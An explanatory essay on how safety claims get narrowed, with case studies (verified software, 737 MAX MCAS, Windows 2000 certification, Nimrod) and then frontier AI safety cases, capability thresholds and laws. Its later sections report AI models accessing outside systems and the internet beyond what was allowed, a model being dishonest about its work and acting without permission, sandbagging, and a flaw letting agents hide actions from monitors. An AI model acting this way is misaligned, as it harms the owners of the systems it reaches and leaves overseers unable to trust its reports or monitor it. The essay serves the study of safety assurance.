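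The central claim for each program was that it correctly followed its protocol, the set of rules by which the computers stay consistent. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that included bugs in the protocols, and found none there. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

- Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network.
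- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the tools that the developers used for verification.

Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each user request in one piece. The network can deliver a request in several pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to read an incomplete one. Chapar's developers used algorithms designed for a reliable network, but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. An old message that arrived twice could overwrite newer data, so one user might see a reply but not the request it answered. The proofs did not cover these cases because the network was outside what the developers had verified.

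One specification bug concerned the property instead. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a program could satisfy it and still carry out a duplicated request twice.

The bugs in the tools are a different kind of problem because they are faults in the evidence, and a broader claim would have relied on the same faulty evidence. Two of the three bugs could lead the tools to approve an incorrect program, in which case S itself might be false. The third could stop the verification from running.

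Any guarantee from formal verification depends on the specification, tools, libraries, operating system and hardware all being correct. Experts know this, but the condition is too broad to suggest that Verdi might crash when a request arrives in pieces. Fonseca and colleagues reported the bugs that were new to the developers, who had confirmed or fixed nearly all of them by the time the study appeared.

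Most of these bugs therefore show a weakness of narrowing. The claim about the protocol appears to have been true, but it was not enough to show that the servers worked. The same study is also good evidence for narrow claims. Mature, unverified systems have many known protocol bugs, whereas verification seems to have removed the kind of bug it covered. With three research prototypes and 16 bugs, the exact proportions don't mean much.

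### The Boeing 737 MAX: a fault without its alarms

Boeing made a similar mistake with people instead of networks. The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. If that sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

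Boeing's engineers rated the hazard of MCAS pushing the nose down when it shouldn't as "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. This rating, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", meant that the hazard would be rare and might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The rating mattered because it determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training.

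The rating relied on Boeing's expectation that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in the flight path or the heavier control column, and respond with the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it. To test the hazard, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a flight simulator as MCAS would and had pilots assess the result.

In the accidents, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS and several alarms. The captain's control column shook to warn that the aircraft was close to stalling, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these alarms. Boeing told the NTSB that the test was about the pilots' response to MCAS, whatever the underlying cause.

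Here S is the claim that pilots respond in time when the stabilizer moves on its own and nothing else is wrong. The missing condition M is that they also respond in time when the column is shaking and they have other alerts to make sense of. Three crews faced that situation:

- On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it on again, found that the problem came back, and switched it off for good. They worked through three emergency checklists and landed safely.
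- The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully correct the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.
- On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The motor seems to have been on again shortly before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board.

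The first crew's success is some evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could handle the fault. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and appropriately. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed across the three flights and that none, including the first crew's, matched Boeing's assumptions.

The FAA openly told manufacturers in its guidance to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, and Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models. But the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed excluded the other alarms without mentioning them, so a reader would have had to work out independently what else a faulty sensor does.

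Such a reader would have had a recent example. After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had kept the crew from quickly diagnosing the problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing's disregard for the letter and spirit of the safety requirements. The NTSB's findings only partly fit that explanation. One federal rule requires manufacturers to consider the warnings that a crew will receive, but Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance. A company that followed the rules more closely might have left the same gap in its safety assessments, and the NTSB recommended that the makers of all other American-certified airliners check theirs for it.

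This was mainly a fault of narrowing, because Boeing listed the right hazard but tested a simpler version of it. The hazard analysis was arguably also at fault, since nobody traced everything a false sensor reading would do in the cockpit. But a longer list of hazards would not have helped if Boeing had tested each one without the alarms it would set off.

### Windows 2000: an exclusion in writing

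In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a security certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer products. Such a certificate normally includes a "protection profile", which sets out the security requirements, and an "evaluation assurance level" (EAL) from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly evaluators have checked that the product meets them. Windows 2000 met the Controlled Access Protection Profile at EAL4.

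The US National Security Agency (NSA) had written that profile, the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual breaches of security. In the introduction, the NSA warns that the profile is not for systems that need protection from determined, hostile and well-funded attackers. The profile also assumes that the administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules. A computer on an office network could meet that last condition, but one connected to the internet could not.

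These assumptions became harder to find as news of the certificate spread. NIAP, the American body that validated the evaluation, named the profile in the summary of its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), on page 4, and listed the assumptions on page 8. Four days later Microsoft (2002) announced a certificate for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The announcement included the assurance level and a quote from an analyst who thought that no computing environment was likely ever to be totally secure, but it left out the profile and all its assumptions. Administrators had a better chance of learning about the assumptions, because Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* explains that they come mainly from the profile.

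Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* to explain the certificate to people who had only heard the announcement. He put the profile into everyday English, saying that users should not connect the computer to the internet or use it for email, and should not install software unless they completely trust its developer. He also argued that an assurance level is useless to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements. For example, someone who needs a program that paints the screen black gains nothing from one that paints it red, however thoroughly evaluators have confirmed that it always does so.

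Shapiro was working on a competing research system, but he was fair about the profile. He acknowledged that it was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that Linux and other commercial Unix-like systems were no better in this respect. He was less fair about the evaluation when he wrote that evaluators at EAL4 do not have to examine the software at all. NIAP records that the evaluators in this case ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added their own.

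In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows and infected many computers running Windows 2000. This did not refute the certificate, because the NSA's conditions did not cover machines that accept connections from strangers. Windows 2000 could meet the profile and still be insecure in the way most of its owners cared about.

The hazard analysis was not at fault, since the NSA had considered hostile attackers and excluded them in writing. Narrowing the claim was also legitimate as long as the conditions stayed attached to the result. The problem arose when people repeated the result without them. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), a blog post on a later round of Microsoft certificates, illustrates the difference those conditions make when it describes the profile's contents as probably not what people first imagine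 when they think of "secure" products.

Even the official documents were not quite consistent about how far users could be trusted. The NSA's profile assumes that authorised users will cooperate in a "benign environment". NIAP also calls the environment relatively benign, but warns that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to get round the security controls. A manager checking whether the certificate covered threats from dishonest employees could have found support for either answer.

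### Nimrod: a hazard that somebody had listed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked and caught fire on an exposed hot pipe.

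BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, when the type had been flying for about 30 years, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the finding that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire around the hot pipe, was in both groups, and nobody had assessed it properly.

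At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task and they could sign it off. The inquiry also found that the company had deliberately not warned its customer about the extent of the danger, according to Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site. That November, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought this should have been a "wake up call", as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports, but the safety case did not lead anyone to deal with the hazard in time.

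Nimrod is a poor argument against precise claims, though people sometimes use it as an argument against safety cases in general. The authors had fire on their list of hazards but did not finish the analysis. They had not replaced "safe" with a measurable property that left fire out. A more precise claim might have helped. Anyone with access to the list could have shown, by counting, that "BAE Systems has assessed and classified every hazard on the list" was false.

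### What pushes authors towards omissions

People tend to claim what they can measure. Boeing could easily make a simulator move the stabilizer, but predicting how a surprised crew would deal with several alarms at once would have been harder. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and that the available qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by then, but that they were still not commonly used. When there is no accepted way to measure something, an assumption is the easiest way to fill the gap, and it can look as well supported as the measurements around it.

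Hazards are more likely to disappear when people look for confirmation. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases because, she argues, people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would prefer engineers to try to show that it is unsafe. An author with many successful tests can choose a precise claim that those tests happen to support, and a hazard can disappear this way even when the tests and the claim are honest.

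The Nimrod inquiry is the best evidence for Leveson's worry among these cases. It found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. It also found that writing the safety case had become a box-ticking exercise. Assurance experts call the result "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. They note a similar complaint from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

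The timing of the Nimrod safety case probably added to the pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the reasons a system is safe have to come from its design, and an assurance case cannot create them. People who start writing the case decades after the design was finished can only look for those reasons, and they know their employer hopes they will find them. If they find a serious hazard, a fleet already in use may have to be grounded.

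Confirmation bias can affect broad claims just as easily, as it did with the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Narrowing a claim gives a biased author more ways to avoid an awkward hazard, but critics also get a definite statement to challenge.

A short result is also easier to pass on than the conditions behind it. Shapiro recommended adding the profile's initials and writing "CAPP/EAL4" instead of "EAL4". With those five extra characters, readers could have looked up the rest, but "EAL4" is simpler, and a higher number sounds better. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complained that people, including some who cited Shapiro, often misunderstand and overstate what such a level means for a product's security.

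Even careful wording can mislead readers who don't know its history. The NSA described the profile as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk, a word Shapiro (2002) called unfortunate in *Windows 2000 declared secure*. He explained that people in the Common Criteria community worried that others would think security assurance was impossibly difficult, so they had begun to use a kind of "grade inflation" when describing what each level achieved.

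Evaluators may not notice what an argument leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to understand the main reasons for believing the claim and to look closely at a few areas, but not to repeat the developers' work or, in general, to examine every detail. This is sensible, since doing all the work twice would be impractical. But it makes an evaluator more likely to notice a bad argument about a hazard than a missing one.

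### Declared and silent exclusions

An exclusion is declared if someone has written it down where the people who rely on the claim can find it, and silent otherwise. "This certificate does not cover determined attackers" is a declared exclusion. The alarms missing from Boeing's assessment were a silent one. The general condition on verified software falls in between, because it is written down but does not mention the network behaviour that caused the trouble.

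Whether an exclusion is stated affects who can act on the hazard. A buyer who reads that a product is not for use against determined attackers can add other protection, keep the computer off the internet or buy something else. Pilots could not take comparable steps, because the assessment of their aircraft did not state what it excluded.

A narrow claim that states its limits can therefore be honest and useful. Shapiro himself thought that the Common Criteria helped customers, because experts write the requirements and customers compare them with their own needs. For an office with a closed network and cooperative staff, the Windows 2000 certificate covered roughly what the buyer needed to know. A certificate that Windows was simply "secure" would have been either false or impossible to check, depending on how the word was read.

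Narrow claims can also show where the remaining danger is. After the developers had verified the protocols in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, Fonseca and colleagues found the remaining bugs in the specifications, the shim layer and the tools around the verifier. These parts typically total only a few hundred lines of code, while each system has between 20,000 and 54,000, so engineers can focus their checks on a small amount of code.

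This defence works only if the claim's users can meet its conditions. A depot that can keep its vehicles indoors in freezing weather could rely on a safety claim that excludes ice, but a depot that has to make deliveries every day of the winter could not.

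## How are claims about frontier AI models narrowed in practice?

A depot can accept a safety claim that excludes ice because its staff can see when the ground freezes. The developer of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, may have millions of customers and cannot list everything they will do with it. Early safety cases for these models therefore started from an easier claim, that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches this "inability argument" for catastrophic risks only, breaking it down into capabilities the model must not have.

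### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument for cyber attacks. Their template narrows the claim like this:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
3. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one of them, the model lets a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice".
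4. The developer chooses tasks to stand in for real attacks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
5. The model scores no higher on those tasks than the apprentice does.

The last statement is easy to check against a table of scores. The steps above it need side-claims, and Goemans and colleagues include several in the template, such as that the tasks are representative of real attacks. They also advise developers to start with the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning would fail for a model that does badly at beginners' exercises but is very good at one advanced skill.

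The template relies mainly on decomposition and substitution. It makes "cyber risk" much more precise but doesn't define "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues left that word vague on purpose. They thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI, so putting a number in the top claim would suggest a rigour that the test scores couldn't support. They also thought somebody else should decide what is acceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. Leaving the word vague is honest, but two assessors who agree about every score can still disagree about the top claim, as the parents of Tim's passenger did.

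The template makes its exclusions clear. It shows weapons and loss of control as separate branches that someone else would have to write. It also includes a claim that individually acceptable risks remain acceptable together, but marks that claim as out of scope. A reader can therefore see that the cyber argument alone does not show that the model is safe.

### Seven days to take a model offline

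Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so for new attacks the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues rebuilt this branch in Assurance 2.0, with invented details for illustration. Part of it looks like this:

- Claim: the maximum time to detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline is 7 days.
  - Subclaims: these cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for shutting the model down.
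    - Evidence for the protocol: the developer tested it successfully.
    - Side-claim: the tests were representative of real conditions.
  - Side-claim: the developer carries out the three activities one after another, without delay between them.

Suppose monitoring takes at most four days, revision at most two, and shutdown at most one. These steps fit within seven days only if no time is lost between them, for example waiting for a meeting, and the side-claim about delays makes that assumption explicit. Barrett and colleagues also attach a defeater to the evidence: staff might not follow the emergency protocol under pressure, and an easy drill in a quiet week would not rule this out.

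The argument still has to connect the seven-day time limit to harm. It does this by substituting a measured claim for the useful one that a new attack using AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The measured claim is that no new type of attack in the past caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection.

These claims are precise enough to challenge. The shutdown claim appears to include the time it takes to detect the attack, but the historical claim only counts losses after detection. If an attack went unnoticed for months, the historical claim would exclude all losses from that period, however large. The 2017 NotPetya malware may also be a counterexample to the historical claim. It spread around the world within hours, and US officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. Whether it refutes the claim depends on how much of that damage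 fell within a week and on whether NotPetya was a "new type" of attack, which would need a definition.

Barrett and colleagues themselves point out another possible defeater: the fragment considers only monetary harm. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers for a week could kill patients while costing far less than $1 billion. Every claim in the fragment could then be true even though the model posed an unacceptable risk, so deaths are an omitted hazard in the sense of the previous section. The repair would be to add a second branch that limits deaths and injuries, which would need its own history and theory.

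The claim also assumes that the developer can switch the model off. Goemans and colleagues note that this assumption fails for an open-source model, because people can copy and share it.

### What developers count as dangerous

Most developers have published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do when a model has them, but not full safety cases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. By severe harm, OpenAI means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and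 another for AI research.

The table paraphrases OpenAI's cyber levels from 2025, a Google DeepMind level from September 2025, and Anthropic's thresholds from 2026.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What still needs a limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | How well defended the targets are |
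| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | How many systems, and which |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much help, and what counts as severe |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known kinds of weapon | How much help is significant |
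| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help stronger groups, such as teams with experts and moderate funds, to make new weapons worse than any past catastrophe | How much help, and to which groups |
| Anthropic, AI research | Double the pace of AI progress for a sustained period | How to measure progress, and for how long |

All of these thresholds are more precise than "dangerous". For OpenAI's Critical level, testers could list well-defended systems and count how many the model breaks into. The weapons thresholds are harder to check, because nobody can ethically run the real experiment. Testers have to use stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory work, and need a theory that links the answers to what a malicious group could achieve.

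Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, but it is easy to measure the wrong thing. Suppose programming takes up half of a research team's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The team now needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so it works about 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold speedup in the activity that is easiest to measure would therefore still fall short of the threshold. If progress did double, somebody would have to work out how much of the change came from AI and how much from extra staff or computers.

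Companies have so far reached different conclusions about whether their models have dangerous capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. A later entry in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of its research and releases, omits the "might" and describes the capabilities as critical. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyber attacks but none of the Critical Capability Levels. By mid-2026 Anthropic was applying its CB-1 safeguards to its strongest models. It judged that they had not reached CB-2, and it had not declared the research threshold crossed.

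OpenAI's decision about Astra shows how a company can use a vague threshold responsibly. OpenAI treated the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold as enough to require stricter controls, without waiting for proof. The vaguer a threshold is, the more it matters what a company assumes when it is unsure whether a model has crossed it.

The decision also makes the 2024 template outdated, because a developer cannot argue that a model is incapable of serious cyber attacks after finding that it has critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, because its framework allows the release of a capable model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework therefore sets a precise threshold for when the company needs safeguards, but uses a broad word, "sufficiently", to define how good they must be.

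### What the thresholds leave out

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Each criterion is a reasonable way to set priorities, but each excludes some hazards from the safety claim. The claim doesn't cover harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired, or harm that people cannot yet measure, however bad it might be.

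Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI put several capabilities that did not yet meet them in a research category. These include long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). It moved persuasion out of the framework and into other company policies. Because OpenAI declared these exclusions, critics can dispute them.

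Sandbagging could weaken the evidence for every other category. If a model can recognise a test of its hacking skills and hold back, a dangerous model is almost as likely to get a low score as a harmless one, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

OpenAI sometimes acts on risks outside its tracked categories. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's reasons from the *Wall Street Journal*: the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking for permission. Neither fault is a tracked capability, so a reader who knew only the published thresholds could not have predicted the decision.

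### How the law defines a catastrophe

Legislators have put numbers on severe harm. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

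- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition is exact about severity, which investigators can check after a disaster by counting the victims and estimating the damage, but it is vague about likelihood. The developer has to judge beforehand whether the risk is foreseeable and material, and the Act gives no probability for that. HSE's guideline for accidents of about this size also limits how often they may happen.

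Because the Act requires a "single incident," a thousand separate frauds that each cost $10 million would not qualify, even though they would add up to $10 billion. The Act also excludes harm from information that was already public in a similar form.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought its definition close to California's. Company frameworks can use quite different thresholds. An incident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California law but would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model poses no significant risk of severe harm, and a reader with California's definition in mind might wrongly assume that the claim covers such an incident.

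The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies set their own risk limits. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on what models can do, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. An assessor can check whether the tiers exist and whether the company kept to them. But the company that proposes the limit also profits from releasing the model, which is the difficulty the depot had with its manufacturer. The Code does at least specify some of the risks companies must assess, including harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI's own framework leaves to other policies.

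OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from getting around oversight.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The outside organisation was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September a research model took advantage of a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after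 security overhaul* (2026) reports. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

Most published safety claims were about situations unlike the one in July. The cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues explicitly supports a decision to deploy a model, and its risk models all involve a human attacker who gets help from the AI. In July, the agents were the attackers, and there was no customer or malicious user. The setting was a test of the kind that developers use as evidence in a safety case.

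OpenAI's High level did not cover the setting either, because it requires safeguards only before deployment. The Critical level also requires them during development, but OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until 7 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework might have applied through its clause about getting round oversight, although the clause's wording, "in some cases", leaves room for argument.

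The legal definitions come closer. California's covers a model's development and use as well as its deployment, and it includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs much less than $1 billion is still far below the law's thresholds for a catastrophe, though it may be evidence that the risk of one is foreseeable.

OpenAI found a similar gap when it gave some of its staff access to a model designed for long tasks, then paused access because of failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence gives such a model more chances to take an unwanted action. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 steps, the chance of seeing it is about 0.2% in a 20-step test but about 39% in a 5,000-step job. OpenAI concluded that tests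 should match the length and variety of real tasks, and built new ones from the failures it had seen. Those tests will catch the same failures again but are less likely to catch new kinds.

The thresholds are still useful. After OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. That finding and the attack on Hugging Face also led it to pause some training for two weeks and keep its largest planned run on hold. A claim that Astra was "reasonably safe" would have set no definite point for taking these steps.

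### Where does the system end?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) had warned about this kind of gap in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They worried that system boundaries in AI safety "are not broad enough", because people consider the algorithm and leave out the users, organisations and infrastructure around it. They point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. The same software can be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another, because the hazards are in its surroundings.

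They also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The faults lay in the requirements, or in the study of hazards and surroundings on which they were based. If AI is similar, even an excellent test of whether a model crosses a threshold may miss the source of accidents. The July incident fits this pattern rather well, because whatever the tests showed about the model's hacking skills, a claim was also needed about the network in which they ran.

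A developer that widens the boundary cannot analyse every setting, because it does not know which products other companies will build on its model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest working through a set of representative applications in detail, as well as the worst cases. They would include everyday uses, since a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that developers have to look beyond intended uses. They find that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

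This reply is less persuasive for training and testing, where the developer owns or rents the computers, chooses the tasks and can read the logs. The developer can check whether its test environment has a route to the internet, even though it may not know what a customer will do with a model next year.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend "guards", which are simple, well-tested components that monitor a complicated one and stop it if it leaves safe limits. They found none in the company frameworks they examined, which relied on adjusting the model itself, an approach they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI's changes after July move towards guards, with stronger isolation and automated monitors. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have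 another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

That is an hour instead of seven days, and an assessor could check it against the logs. But as with the seven-day claim, time is counted only from when somebody or something notices. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Staff could have met both 30-minute limits every time and never learned of those actions. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when The Straits Times reported it in October.

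### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases that cover frontier training itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts. Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave, for example by never rewarding it for cheating on a task. Containment should keep the model inside its test environment. Engineers should attack that environment with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps. Monitoring should detect misbehaviour, alert somebody on call and pause the run automatically.

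Combining the three parts helps because serious harm requires all of them to fail. Suppose each fails in one run out of ten. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in one run out of 1,000. But a model that can escape containment may also be able to evade monitoring. If monitoring fails in half of the runs in which a misaligned model escapes, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 of runs, or one in 200. A safety case for training therefore needs a side-claim about how much the failures depend on one another, supported by tests that attack the monitor and the containment at the same time.

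OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment inside or outside the company. The 2024 template covered deployment but left out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing the guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice, but was not sure that it would be enough.

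OpenAI went further in November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also set out a rule that frontier training should have no live access to the internet. A single successful connection would refute a claim that this rule was followed, but that claim covers only containment. A model trained entirely offline could still misbehave as soon as a customer connects it to a browser.

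That month OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations assess parts of its work. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz reproduces its plan in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It amounts to testing these claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
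- No model has attempted it in internal use.
- If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

These claims are much narrower than "the model is aligned", and each calls for different evidence. One genuine attempt in the logs would refute the claim about internal use, if the logs are complete. It is harder to draw a useful conclusion from the claim about tests. As in the reactor example, 30,000 clean tests would support a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If staff ran a million sessions a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100 attempts daily. The calculation also assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and some can now tell the difference.

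The four claims could all be true of a model that causes trouble openly. For instance, GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to proceed without permission might not count as covert subversion, so a separate claim has to cover it.

### What an outsider would need to see

Apollo may publish its conclusions and its limitations, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence. Apollo can then explain how the omissions affect its findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

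In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, state its scope, and name the materials needed to check it. For the claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, the materials are the prompts, the method of judging answers, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. For the claim that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons, the materials are the experts' procedure, the scope of their tests, and the threshold with the reasons for it. Developers almost never publish the procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

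The strength of the claim would then depend on who can see the materials:

| Access | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Public | Whatever the evidence ordinarily supports |
| Confidential review by a panel or approved auditors | A strong claim, with qualifications |
| Nobody outside can review the materials | Background or description only, and not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

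In Assurance 2.0 terms, authors who cannot show their materials would have to stop at the measured claim. They could report that they ran a test, but not that the model is safe enough. This would prevent a common kind of overstatement, but it would also leave the safety question unanswered where the stakes are highest, since tests too dangerous to share are often about weapons. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would still need an answer, and would have to get it from people with access to the secret tests.

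The proposal also covers only papers at one conference. Companies announce most of their determinations in their own reports, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss one such case, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as an example of relatively good practice. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations, but important parts of the risk assessment remained secret and no outsider could reproduce the main safety findings.

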